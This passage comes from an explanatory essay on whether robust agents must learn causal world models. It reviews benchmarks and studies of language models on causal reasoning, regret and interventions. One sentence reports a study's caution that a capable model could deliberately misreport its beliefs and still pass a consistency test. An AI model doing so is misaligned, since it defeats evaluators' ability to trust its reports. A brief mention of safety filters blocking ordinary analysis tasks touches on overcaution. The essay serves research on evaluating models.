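| Interventions | Every mixture of local interventions | A few types of question |
| Measure of success | Regret, with a limit in every situation | Share of correct answers |

We could try to supply the missing utility by counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The prompt would then contain everything that determines the utility of an answer, so a single policy, working out the answer from the prompt, would be best for any mixture of stories the tester used. The theorem's second assumption excludes such tasks. We can't learn anything about the wiring from the perfect record of the engineer who can hear the pump, and the language model is in the same position.

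The number of interventions also differs greatly. A tester can leave each variable in the alarm story alone, fix it at either value or flip it. Three variables give 64 combinations, counting the one that changes nothing. The theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of these combinations.

### Changed worlds and changed wording

Researchers do sometimes change the stories, but only some of these changes alter the world a story describes. *RE-IMAGINE* includes both kinds of change. One variation adds that the children go to school on 80 per cent of days, and another begins with an unrelated story about a man, a candle and a dark room. Neither addition affects the couple or the alarm, so the right answer stays the same. These two variations test whether a language model can ignore irrelevant text, which is a different kind of robustness from the one in the theorem.

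A third variation changes the world by raising from 0.08 to 0.25 the probability that the alarm rings when nobody sets it. The husband's direct effect falls from 0.32 to 0.28, and the answer is still yes. No value of this probability would change the answer, because even if the alarm always rang when nobody set it, the direct effect would still be positive, at 0.08. A language model that overlooked the change would therefore still be right. A better test would raise the probability that the alarm rings when only the wife sets it from 0.54 to 1, which makes the direct effect slightly negative.

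This change is also not a local intervention, because it alters how the alarm works only when neither of them has set it. More importantly, the prompt gives the new probability, so the model has much less to work out than the agent in the theorem. That agent is told only what somebody has done, such as fixing the light on, and must work out the consequences from what it already knows.

### Accuracy and regret

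Accuracy on yes-or-no questions neither guarantees low regret nor follows from it. Suppose an engineer again has to guess whether the pump is running, without seeing the light. We also ask the engineer whether fixing the light on makes the pump more likely to run than fixing it off. The table shows two engineers in different buildings, with the probability that the pump runs with the light off and with it on.

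| | True probabilities (light off, light on) | What the engineer believes | Answer to the causal question | Regret with the light fixed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.45 | Yes (right) | 0.80 |
| Second engineer | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.60 | No (wrong) | 0 |

The first engineer knows that the light matters but greatly underestimates how much. With the light fixed on, they guess "off" and are right 10 per cent of the time, when they could be right 90 per cent. The second engineer wrongly believes that the light makes no difference, but guesses "on" in both cases, which is the best guess. As long as the light stayed hidden, this engineer's regret would never exceed about 0.03, however a tester mixed interventions. The arrow this engineer leaves out is an example of the weak arrows that the reconstruction in Theorem 2 can miss.

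The engineer's guesses, like the answers to CLadder's questions, are yes or no. But CLadder's questions are mostly about the direction of an effect or a comparison, whereas the theorem's tester measures a probability by varying q until the guess changes. A tester could do the same with a vignette by asking whether the alarm is more likely than not to ring under each of a series of mixtures.

Accuracy is also an average over questions, whereas a regret bound has to hold in every situation. A language model that gets 95 per cent of the questions right may still be wrong on those where mistakes are most serious.

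### Inferring beliefs about diet and blood pressure

If the prompt leaves out the causal structure, the language model has to use what it learned in training. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, the commentary that objected to telling the agent about interventions, suggests finding out what the model learned by treating it as the theorem's agent. A tester would describe each intervention in words, such as "your dietary habits are set to X", and reconstruct a causal model from the language model's choices. The variables could be detailed, such as salt intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, or broad, such as diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy.

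Suppose the language model has to guess whether a randomly chosen adult will have high blood pressure after a year, and earns 1 point for being right. The tester says that everyone in the group will eat a salty diet, but that with probability 1 − q the person will be given a drug that keeps their blood pressure normal. If the language model switches from "normal" to "high" as q rises past 5/6, its choices imply that the probability of high blood pressure on a salty diet is 0.6. The tester then describes a low-salt diet where, with probability 1 − q, the person will be given a drug that is certain to cause high blood pressure. If the language model switches from "high" to "normal" as q rises past 5/7, the implied probability of high blood pressure on a low-salt diet is 0.3.

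The language model therefore acts as if salt raises the probability of high blood pressure from 0.3 to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the same method could show whether the model treats stiff arteries as a cause or a consequence of high blood pressure.

No published study appears to have carried out this whole procedure on a language model. The closest is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which inferred the probabilities that language models assigned to events from the choices the models made. It used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the secret werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had 16 separate prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

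Some of the decisions were bets at different odds. A bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when the event's probability exceeds 1/(r + 1). A language model that accepts a bet at r = 4 but refuses it at r = 2 therefore acts as if the probability is between 20 and 33 per cent. This works like a switch point, but the tester varies the payoffs instead of mixing interventions.

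For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief per case predicted most of the other answers well. These models also acted similarly whether the prompt described a bet, a probability threshold or how bad each of two kinds of error would be. Weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities. The proof's method assumes that the agent pursues exactly the stated utility, so applying it to these models' choices would underestimate the probability they assigned to the event.

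It is also unclear what counts as the agent. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning several times for each case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was given. Different runs of the same model could therefore imply different causal beliefs, and a tester would have to decide whether to reconstruct beliefs from one run or from the model's choices across many runs.

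Most of these beliefs are about facts, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Beliefs about the experiments are an exception, since the two conditions are different interventions. But each of those beliefs is a single number about which condition will have the higher average result, so together they don't amount to a causal graph.

### Consistent beliefs can be false

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same kind of inference for human decision makers. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) proves that if a person's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, an observer can represent those preferences with a causal model, a probability distribution over outside factors, and a utility function over outcomes. It also shows when the causal model is unique. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) gives axioms under which preferences determine a unique causal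 graph.

In *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021), the decision maker applies a fixed causal graph to a dataset before choosing an action. For example, two engineers could read the same log of the light and the pump, and only the one who believes the light starts the pump would switch on the light to start the pump. An observer could infer each engineer's graph from that choice, but not which engineer is right.

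The same is true of the blood pressure example, where the tester never measured anybody's blood pressure. The switch points show which beliefs the language model's choices imply, and they would be the same if all those beliefs were false. Suppose that, on a salty diet, the true probability of high blood pressure is 0.4 rather than 0.6. The language model's guess of "high" then has a regret of 0.2, but a tester who doesn't know the true probability can't calculate that. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the regret bound connects the agent's beliefs to the world. Without it, the tester can describe the language model's causal beliefs but has no guarantee that they are true.

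The tester could get some true probabilities from medical trials. But if the results have been published, the language model's training data may include them, in which case the questions would be familiar. If nobody has run the trial, there is no result to compare the model's answer with. Finished trials that haven't been published yet would avoid both problems, but they would cover only a few of the interventions that the theorem requires.

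Even a claim about beliefs alone needs checking. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that language models stated with the decisions they made in four diagnostic tasks. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. If the stated probability includes everything the model knows about a patient, the model's decision shouldn't help to predict whether the patient is ill once we know that probability. The decision did help in every combination of model and task, though only slightly for the strongest models.

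Yamin and colleagues add that passing their tests would be closer to not ruling out that a model holds a belief than to proving that it does. A capable enough model could also misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass.

### Agents whose results we can measure

A language model is more like the theorem's agent when it works in software or a simulation. The tester can then keep the environment the same from one test to the next, define a utility such as the number of correct predictions, and run the system to see what each intervention does.

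Suppose a language model has been working with a simulated website and now has to predict whether a page will load within a second. The tester switches off the cache, which stores copies of recent pages, and tells the language model so. The tester runs the simulation 1,000 times, and the page loads within a second in 62 per cent of runs, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Predicting "slow" therefore has a regret of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, give or take 0.06. Calculating the regret for a prediction about blood pressure would require a trial. If the language model acts on the website instead of predicting, the later theorems about actions and goals are relevant.

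The tester still has to keep the causal structure out of the prompt. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares versions of an agent that receive different causal information, in structured software interfaces, physical settings described in language, and causal systems where the experimenters control the interventions. One version receives the true causal structure. Another uses causal dependencies recovered from interventions and their results, and a third predicts from observed sequences of events with no explicit causal structure. Good decisions by the first version would show that it can use a given model, as good answers to CLadder's vignettes do. The second version is more relevant to learning, but if a separate program recovers the dependencies, the agent's success doesn't show that the language model learned them.

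Documentation and source code can also reveal the causal structure. A line of code that sends a request to the database only when the cache is empty is equivalent to a causal arrow from the cache to the database. An agent that reads thousands of such lines and works out how the website will behave has done something harder than reading CLadder's list of arrows, and we could reasonably say that it learned a causal model from the code. To test whether it can learn one from experience, the tester would have to hide the code and let the agent experiment on the website.

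The agent should run those experiments before the tester switches off the cache. An agent that experiments afterwards, like the doctor who tries out treatments, may not have known the causal model beforehand. The tester should then announce the change and record the agent's decision before the agent can observe any results.

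## How do language models do when causal problems are changed?

Researchers have altered causal problems in many ways to see whether language models still solve them, but only some of these changes are interventions. In the pump example, a tester could call the pump a "blaong" or add a sentence about the weather. Either would change only the wording of the problem, because every cause, probability and right answer stays the same. Forcing the light to stay on is a local intervention. The tester could also install a less sensitive sensor, which changes a mechanism, or switch to a different machine, which is a new environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about an agent that copes with local interventions within one environment.

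Renaming the pump doesn't change how often the card with "Y = X" written on it is right, so a surface change can't reveal that the card lacks a causal model. An intervention can, such as setting the light by coin toss in world B, where the pump powers the light. Surface changes can still reveal that a language model depends on familiar words.

### New words for the same causes

Yu and Zhou (*Caliper*, 2026) replaced the variable names in CLadder's questions with placeholders. Smoking became X₁ and cancer became X₂, while the graph, the probabilities and the right answers stayed the same. On average, five small models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) answered 61.8 per cent of the original interventional questions correctly, but only 54.2 per cent of the altered ones. Guessing would score about 50. The drop was larger in stories with well-known causes, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking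 (12.1 points). Placeholders made almost no difference to questions that already used nonsense words, so awkward notation probably doesn't explain the drop.

Accuracy on observational questions didn't drop either. Yu and Zhou take this as evidence that the placeholders didn't simply make everything harder. But the models had answered only 50.8 per cent of the original observational questions correctly, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

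Nine larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, lost 6.7 points on average. Yu and Zhou conclude that current models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without familiar words. But their main tests required an immediate yes or no, even though questions like the one about the couple's alarm clock take several steps of arithmetic. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every recent model. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did equally well on CLadder's ordinary and nonsense stories.

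Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on questions about an effect with two independent causes. For example, rain and a burst pipe can each make a street wet. Seeing a wet street makes rain more likely, but learning that a pipe has burst makes it less likely again. Psychologists call this explaining away. Dettki and colleagues fitted the answers with a simple formula for the probability that the effect doesn't occur:

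$$P(\text{no effect}) = (1-b)\,(1-m_1C_1)\,(1-m_2C_2)$$

Each C is 1 if that cause is present and 0 if absent, m is the strength of the cause, and b is the probability that something else produces the effect. Suppose rain and a burst pipe each have probability 0.5, both strengths are 0.8, and b is 0.1. If the street is wet, the probability that it rained is 0.89 when the pipe is intact and 0.54 when it has burst, a difference of 0.35. The students' judgements differed by about 0.1 between the two cases, and most language models' judgements differed by more than the students' did.

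The questions didn't state any probabilities, so they had no single right answer. Dettki and colleagues looked at whether each model's pattern of judgements stayed the same across eight versions, which varied in whether they used everyday names or random strings, included irrelevant text, and told the model to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern was nearly the same in all eight. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's pattern varied much more when it answered directly than when it reasoned step by step. The students saw only the everyday version without irrelevant text, so we don't know whether people's judgements would have been as stable.

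Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently didn't need familiar words to apply a causal graph. But the prompt stated the graph, and the questions were all observational, about the probability of one variable given the values of others. The stability therefore isn't evidence of how the model would handle an intervention.

Newer models have passed a similar check on harder problems. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generate data-analysis tasks from hidden causal models. Each task has a table of data and a story that describes the causal relationships. They report that results were stable when they changed only the story and the variable names. Some tasks ask for an effect that the graph and the data don't determine, and the right response is then to abstain. Only about 34 tasks were scored as right or wrong, and each model attempted them three times. On these, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 96 per cent of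 the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 69 per cent, though safety filters from Claude's provider blocked some tasks.

The order in which a story mentions events is also part of its surface. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on stories about chains of 4 to 20 events. In one story, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, but the text mentions the fundraiser first. GPT-4o answered questions about what caused what much less accurately when the story mentioned events in reverse order. Three graduate students reconstructed the right order in more than 98 per cent of 150 sampled stories, so the stories weren't ambiguous.

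The researchers then asked GPT-4o to write down the whole causal graph of a story, and they read the answers off the graph themselves. Accuracy was as high for backward stories as for forward ones. When they gave the graph back to GPT-4o along with the story and asked it to answer, the improvement disappeared. The same happened with stories that contradicted common knowledge, such as one in which lack of sleep makes somebody happy. A wrong answer therefore needn't mean that a model couldn't work out the causal structure, since GPT-4o could extract the right graph and still answer wrongly. The three models tested date from 2024, so we can infer little about current models from their error rates.

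### Interventions with the causal model in the prompt

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) tests interventions on systems that the language model has never seen. Each prompt contains a system written as a short computer program with up to ten variables. The language model has to predict every variable after somebody sets one or more of them, or say what would have happened in a given case if somebody had done so. Running the program gives the right answer.

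They also used such programs for training. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempted many questions about systems whose variables had four-letter nonsense names, and they then trained it on its correct solutions. None of the training systems was medical. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new systems.

| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
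| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 44.7 | 60.9 |

Even GPT-5.5's scores look low, partly because an answer counts only if every variable is right. A model with an independent 92 per cent chance of getting each of ten variables right would get all ten right only 43 per cent of the time.

Setting variables to chosen values is a local intervention, so the questions are of the right kind for the theorem. But the program in the prompt is a complete causal model of the system, so a correct answer shows that the language model can calculate with a causal model it is given, as a correct answer to a CLadder question can. The training improved this skill on medical systems and on systems described in words, so the model learned something more general than facts about particular variables. But the improvement was only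 about half as large on medical systems, and Astorga and colleagues warn that their results don't guarantee that the model has learned fully invariant mechanisms.

### Working out the mechanisms from data

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) leaves the causal model out of the prompt. The language model receives tables of data from a small system of yes-or-no variables under several interventions, and must write a rule for each variable that others affect, such as "Y is the opposite of R". A program then fixes some variables at values the tables didn't cover, calculates the others from these rules, and compares the results with those of the real system.

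The table below gives results for 250 problems in which the prompt doesn't reveal the order of causes and effects. Each language model had one attempt and no tools. The last two rows give results for conventional search programs.

| | Rules fit all the data shown (%) | Rules also fit all the new interventions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4 | 12.0 |
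| Symbolic search | 90.0 | 53.6 |
| Search guided by causal discovery software | 99.6 | 62.0 |

Failing on a new intervention doesn't always mean reasoning badly, because more than one causal model can fit the data. The guided search, for example, fitted the data almost every time, but its rules still got at least one new intervention wrong in 38 per cent of the problems. When GPT-5.4's rules fitted the data, they also fitted all the new interventions 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for the guided search. So most of GPT-5.4's shortfall came from problems where it didn't find rules that fitted the data.

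GPT-5.4 usually got much of the causal graph right, with an F1 score of 0.891 for direct causes, but it found every direct cause of every variable in only 28 per cent of the problems. The models did better when the prompt gave the order of causes and effects. Batzoglou added interventions to the data until they ruled out all the alternative rules that the searches had found. The advantage remained, so ambiguous evidence alone doesn't explain it.

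Success on this test would be strong evidence that a language model had worked out a causal model, because it writes the causal model down and a program checks it on unseen interventions. But the prompt gives the language model the evidence to work from, including evidence from interventions. The test therefore measures whether a language model can build a causal model of a new system when it needs one, whereas the agent in the theorem must already know how the system works before anyone announces a change.

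### Learning a system during training

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) allows a more direct comparison with that agent because it puts the evidence in the training data. The researchers invented systems of yes-or-no variables, turned observations of them into text, and fine-tuned language models on the text. They asked the models to make simple predictions and to answer observational and interventional questions.

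The models learned individual mechanisms but struggled to combine them into new causal chains. In the pump example, a model might learn that the light starts the pump and that the pump fills a tank, but fail to predict that turning on the light will fill the tank. This matters because truncated factorisation requires multiplying the factors of several mechanisms to predict an intervention's effect further down the chain.

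The fine-tuned models could handle a shifted distribution if their training had included some examples from it. The theorem requires more than this, because a model could learn a separate rule for each shift it has seen. The paper concludes that language models take in local causal information without forming an accurate causal model. The results suggest that a tester couldn't reconstruct an accurate model of the whole system from these models' answers, but they don't rule out that other training would produce one.

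Combining mechanisms can also be hard when the prompt contains all the information needed. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a mathematical word problem. Errors increased as the causal paths became more complex for every model except o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

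A network can also learn to use interventional evidence and then fail to use it because of other material in the prompt. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small networks from scratch on numerical records from artificial systems. The network read four records and had to predict Y after somebody set X to a given value. Each test system contained a hidden factor that made the correlation misleading, like the patients' age in the clinic example. X and Y were negatively correlated, although the true effect of X on Y was positive.

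| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are counts out of 50 systems. The four wrong directions in the last row are about as many as we would expect by chance, because even a perfect method would get the direction wrong about 9 per cent of the time with such noisy records. The 29 in the first row are not clear reasoning errors either, since no one can work out the effect from observations alone when a hidden factor influences both variables.

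The networks in the middle row had seen interventions on X, but often followed the correlation instead. When Xun deleted the observations from the prompt of one of these networks, without retraining it, the network got the direction right in 7 of the 9 systems tested. It had learned to use interventions, but the observations interfered. The main networks had only about 26 million parameters and were never trained on ordinary text, so large language models may not behave the same way, although the interference persisted in a version with 930 million parameters.

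### Correct predictions with a wrong graph

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite combination in *CausaLab*, where an agent predicts well but describes the causes badly. The agent works in an imaginary laboratory where a hidden causal model connects a crystal's properties, such as temperature and radiation, to its frequency. The agent receives records of earlier crystals and, in some versions of the task, can experiment on one crystal. It must predict the frequency of another crystal and state the causal graph.

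On systems of six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time when it had only the records, but the F1 score of its causal graph was 0.471. When it could also run experiments, the F1 score rose to 0.80, but the accuracy of its predictions fell to 80 per cent.

GPT-5.2 did well on new crystals without recovering the causal graph. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's second assumption excludes tasks like this one. The agent can see every property of the crystal except the frequency, and a fixed formula gives that frequency from its direct causes, so an agent that knows the formula doesn't need to know the rest of the graph.

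The other arrows would matter if the tester announced an intervention on one property and asked for the frequency before showing its effects on the rest. For example, if radiation affects frequency only through temperature, the agent would have to know both links. The experiments in CausaLab would suit this test. They change a property by a fixed amount and leave the influence of its causes in place, which still counts as a local intervention.

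### Pulleys and other minds

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave language models computer code for drawings of pulley systems and asked for the mechanical advantage of each system. A mechanical advantage of 2 halves the force needed to lift a weight. The models were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five possible answers. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, which suggests they were partly counting pulleys.

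Counting pulleys often gives a good estimate because systems with more pulleys tend to have a higher mechanical advantage. Like the card, though, it fails when the causes change. Robertson and Wolff first paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts, and the models identified the working one with an F1 score of 0.8. They then replaced the jumbles with systems that were fully connected but passed no force to the weight. This amounts to an intervention that fixes the force at zero, though the drawing showed the altered system. The F1 score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give.

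These models either didn't trace how force travels through the ropes or didn't do it well enough. The tests ran between February 2024 and May 2025 on versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so newer models may do better.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) examines a different mechanism, how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. In the first setting, a character stands next to a box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each may contain apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which container the character would open in each of the 243 combinations of what the containers held, what the character believed they held, and which fruit the character liked. This resembles a series of interventions that fix every cause of the choice.

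GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a set of rules that combined beliefs, desires and effort in the way people are thought to. But those rules predict "box" in 85 per cent of cases, so always answering "box" would also agree with them most of the time. The second setting replaced the containers with two films, starting in 5 and 90 minutes, and the fruit with action and romance. The same rules apply, so a model that used them should make matching predictions in both settings. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. It was 0.78 when GPT-4o had to work out what the character believed, and 0.18 when it had to work out what the character liked.

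Muchovej and colleagues regard the two settings as logically equivalent, which would mean that only the surface of the problem changed. That is debatable, because waiting another 85 minutes may be a much greater burden than walking 50 steps, so a reader could reasonably predict different choices in the two settings.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by staying within one setting. GPT-4o first explained a choice by inferring what the character believed or liked. The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o would predict the same choice from that belief or desire. A system that used one causal model for both the explanation and the prediction should nearly always predict the same choice, but GPT-4o often didn't. This is better evidence that GPT-4o didn't use a single causal model to produce its answers. But the researchers tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

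### Finding out what went wrong

The most recent models have had to collect causal evidence themselves. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has fallen. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assign their causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is an unreliable guide.

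To pass, an agent must recommend a fix that achieves at least 90 per cent of the improvement the best fix would bring, and give a largely correct account of the causes. The first requirement works like a regret bound for a single situation. GPT-6 Astra met both requirements in 43 per cent of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights did so in fewer than 4 per cent.

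Success depended heavily on the type of fault. The table shows how often the recommended fix worked, whether or not the explanation of the causes was right.

| What makes the fault hard to find | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6.1 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves only the reported result | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| The hidden cause responds to only one setting | 65 | 83 | 61 |
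| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes both need a fix | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 found a working fix in 36.5 per cent of all systems, about twice as often as it passed both tests. So in many cases it repaired the system but gave a wrong account of the causes. This is possible because an agent can find a combination of controls that works in one situation without having a full causal model.

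Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations went wrong. Most of the models with downloadable weights separately tested a control that acts on the true cause in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often failed to find the right amount or combination. Agents that tried a working fix nearly always recommended it, so the main difficulty was deciding what to try.

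Answering a causal question someone else has chosen is a different skill from repairing a system. In another part of the benchmark, agents could collect data to answer yes-or-no questions about effects and probabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96 per cent of these correctly, although it almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, answered 62 per cent correctly with the same setup.

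The agent's experiments are interventions, but the test differs from the theorem in its timing. The agent isn't told what the fault was and learns about the system by experimenting after the fault has occurred. Like the doctor who tries out treatments on a changed population, it may succeed without having known the causal model beforehand. To match the theorem, the test would need a second stage in which the agent is told about a new change to the repaired system and has to respond without further experiments.

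### Do errors show that there is no causal model?

Researchers often take errors on altered problems as evidence that a language model only matches patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this inference by giving the same everyday problems to 46 language models and 142 people. In one problem, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and language models nearly always get this right. If the soup is on the table instead, the intended answer is "colder", and both often get it wrong.

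People answered 71 per cent of all the problems correctly. Their errors don't seem to be careless, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when shown the same problems again, and even defended them. Some answers may reflect a reasonable reading of the story, since somebody who turns on a stove near a bowl of soup may be about to heat the soup. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

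Many of the language models had difficulty with the same types of problem as people did, so sensitivity to a single word can't by itself distinguish language models from people. The resemblance was weaker for the most accurate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (90 per cent correct) and GPT-5.2 (87 per cent), so the results don't show that the best models reason as people do.

If such errors proved that a language model had no causal model of stoves and soup, they would prove the same about most of the participants. Studdiford and Lupyan partly accept this. Drawing also on experiments inside the networks, they argue that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. Alternatively, people may have the causal model but not always use it. When the story said that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, and the same participants had to say where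 the soup was, they usually chose "table".

Richens and Everitt's theorems also don't support inferring from a language model's errors that it lacks a causal model. That inference requires the converse of Theorem 2, that any agent with a causal model will have low regret. Theorem 3 comes close, but it shows only that an agent with the causal model could calculate good decisions. The agent could still make mistakes. For example, a language model can extract the right causal graph from a story and then answer without using it.

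Errors matter more if "has a causal model" means that somebody could reconstruct one from the system's choices. If a tester treated the participants' predictions about the soup as decisions, the stove in the reconstructed model would warm soup that was on the table.

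## How many changes must a model withstand, and which ones?

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions, but a tester can try only some of them. A tester can do four things with each yes-or-no variable (leave it alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or flip it), so ten variables allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one test per second, trying them all would take about 12 days, but with twenty variables it would take about 35,000 years. A tester can also mix any two combinations in any proportion, so the number of mixtures is infinite.

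Reconstructing a causal model takes far fewer tests. For each of the ten variables, the method in the proof needs at most 512 probabilities, one for each setting of the other nine, and it gets each probability from a switch point. If the agent switches only once, seven decisions are enough to locate a switch point to within 0.01, because each decision halves the remaining range. The reconstruction therefore takes at most 5,120 × 7 = 35,840 decisions. But the tester then knows only how the agent behaved in those decisions. Predicting that it would also act on the reconstructed model under other interventions requires separate evidence.

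### What a random sample supports

Suppose the tester draws 300 of the million combinations at random, and the agent's regret stays below the limit in all of them. If the agent failed on a fraction f of all combinations, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when f is just under 1 per cent, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, after n passes in a row, the tester can say with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 passes.

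The sample can't bound the worst-case regret. One per cent of the combinations is more than 10,000, and the regret in any of these could be as large as the task allows. If the agent failed under exactly one combination, 300 random draws would miss it 99.97 per cent of the time. Sampling suits theorems about average regret better, since a random sample can estimate an average. Even then, as Nayebi points out, no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that its goals never test.

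The limit of 1 per cent also applies only to shifts drawn in the same way. A uniform draw changes 7.5 of the ten variables on average. People often change one thing at a time, but only 30 of the million combinations change a single variable, so a sample of 300 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including one. Half of the draws also fix the variable the agent has to guess, so the announcement reveals the answer. A better plan would be to test all 30 changes to one variable, all 405 changes to two, and a random 300 of the 3,240 changes to three, with a separate limit for each group.

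### Robust without the causal structure

A system can pass many tests without any causal knowledge if the shifts leave the best action unchanged. In world A, where the light starts the pump, the card that reads "Y = X" has zero regret under every intervention on the light, because the best guess is still that the pump matches the light. No number of tests that change only the light would reveal a fault in the card. An engineer who wrongly believed that the pump powers the light would do worse than the card whenever someone fixed the light off.

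Shifts can also be too similar to the training examples. If there are ten variables and 30 possible changes to a single variable, a model could store the best response to each change. It would then pass every test that changes one variable, but it might fail when two change at once.

Other shifts are too small to matter. In world B, where the pump powers the light, suppose that on a fraction r of days a coin toss decides whether the light is on, and that the engineer knows r but not which days these are. The card's accuracy is then 0.8 − 0.3r. No other rule does better until r exceeds two thirds, so the card's regret stays at zero while its accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent. Even when the coin sets the light every day, the card's regret is only 0.1, so a tester who allowed that much regret would never reject the card because of this shift.

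Richens and Everitt accept that learned habits, without causal knowledge, may be enough for low regret in many real tasks. They also expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still shows some causal knowledge, though less than a complete causal model. The pump examples suggest that the amount of causal knowledge shown depends more on which shifts are in the set than on how many.

### Causes and symptoms as predictors

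Many machine learning researchers have hoped that predictors based on causes would perform best in new settings, and a mathematical result supports this hope. Suppose a predictor can use every direct cause of an outcome, and a new setting differs from the old one only through interventions on the predictor's inputs. Then the right formula based on the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error over all such interventions, however large they are.

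In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested how far this helps with real data. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as different groups of people. For each task, they sorted the inputs, or features, by their relation to the outcome. In predicting diabetes, for example, they classified education and former smoking as causes, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure as an effect.

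In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original domains and the new one. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than predictors that used only causes. The causal predictor lost less accuracy only in the hospital mortality task, and it did so by always giving the most common answer. In the five tasks with features that were effects of the outcome, adding these features to the causes always improved accuracy in the new domain. Special methods for finding stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary methods that used the arguably causal features.

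Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably sorted some features incorrectly, so they also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. These sets almost never did significantly better than using all the features. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested helped. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exceptions don't support the case for causal predictors.

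Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory, but show that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. The data may lack some direct causes, and the shifts may be too mild. In their artificial examples, causal features did best only after a strong shift. They add that if the domains are just reweightings of one another, the best predictor in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as when a new domain has more smokers but smokers have the same risk as before. If the weights also depend on the outcome, the best predictor could change.

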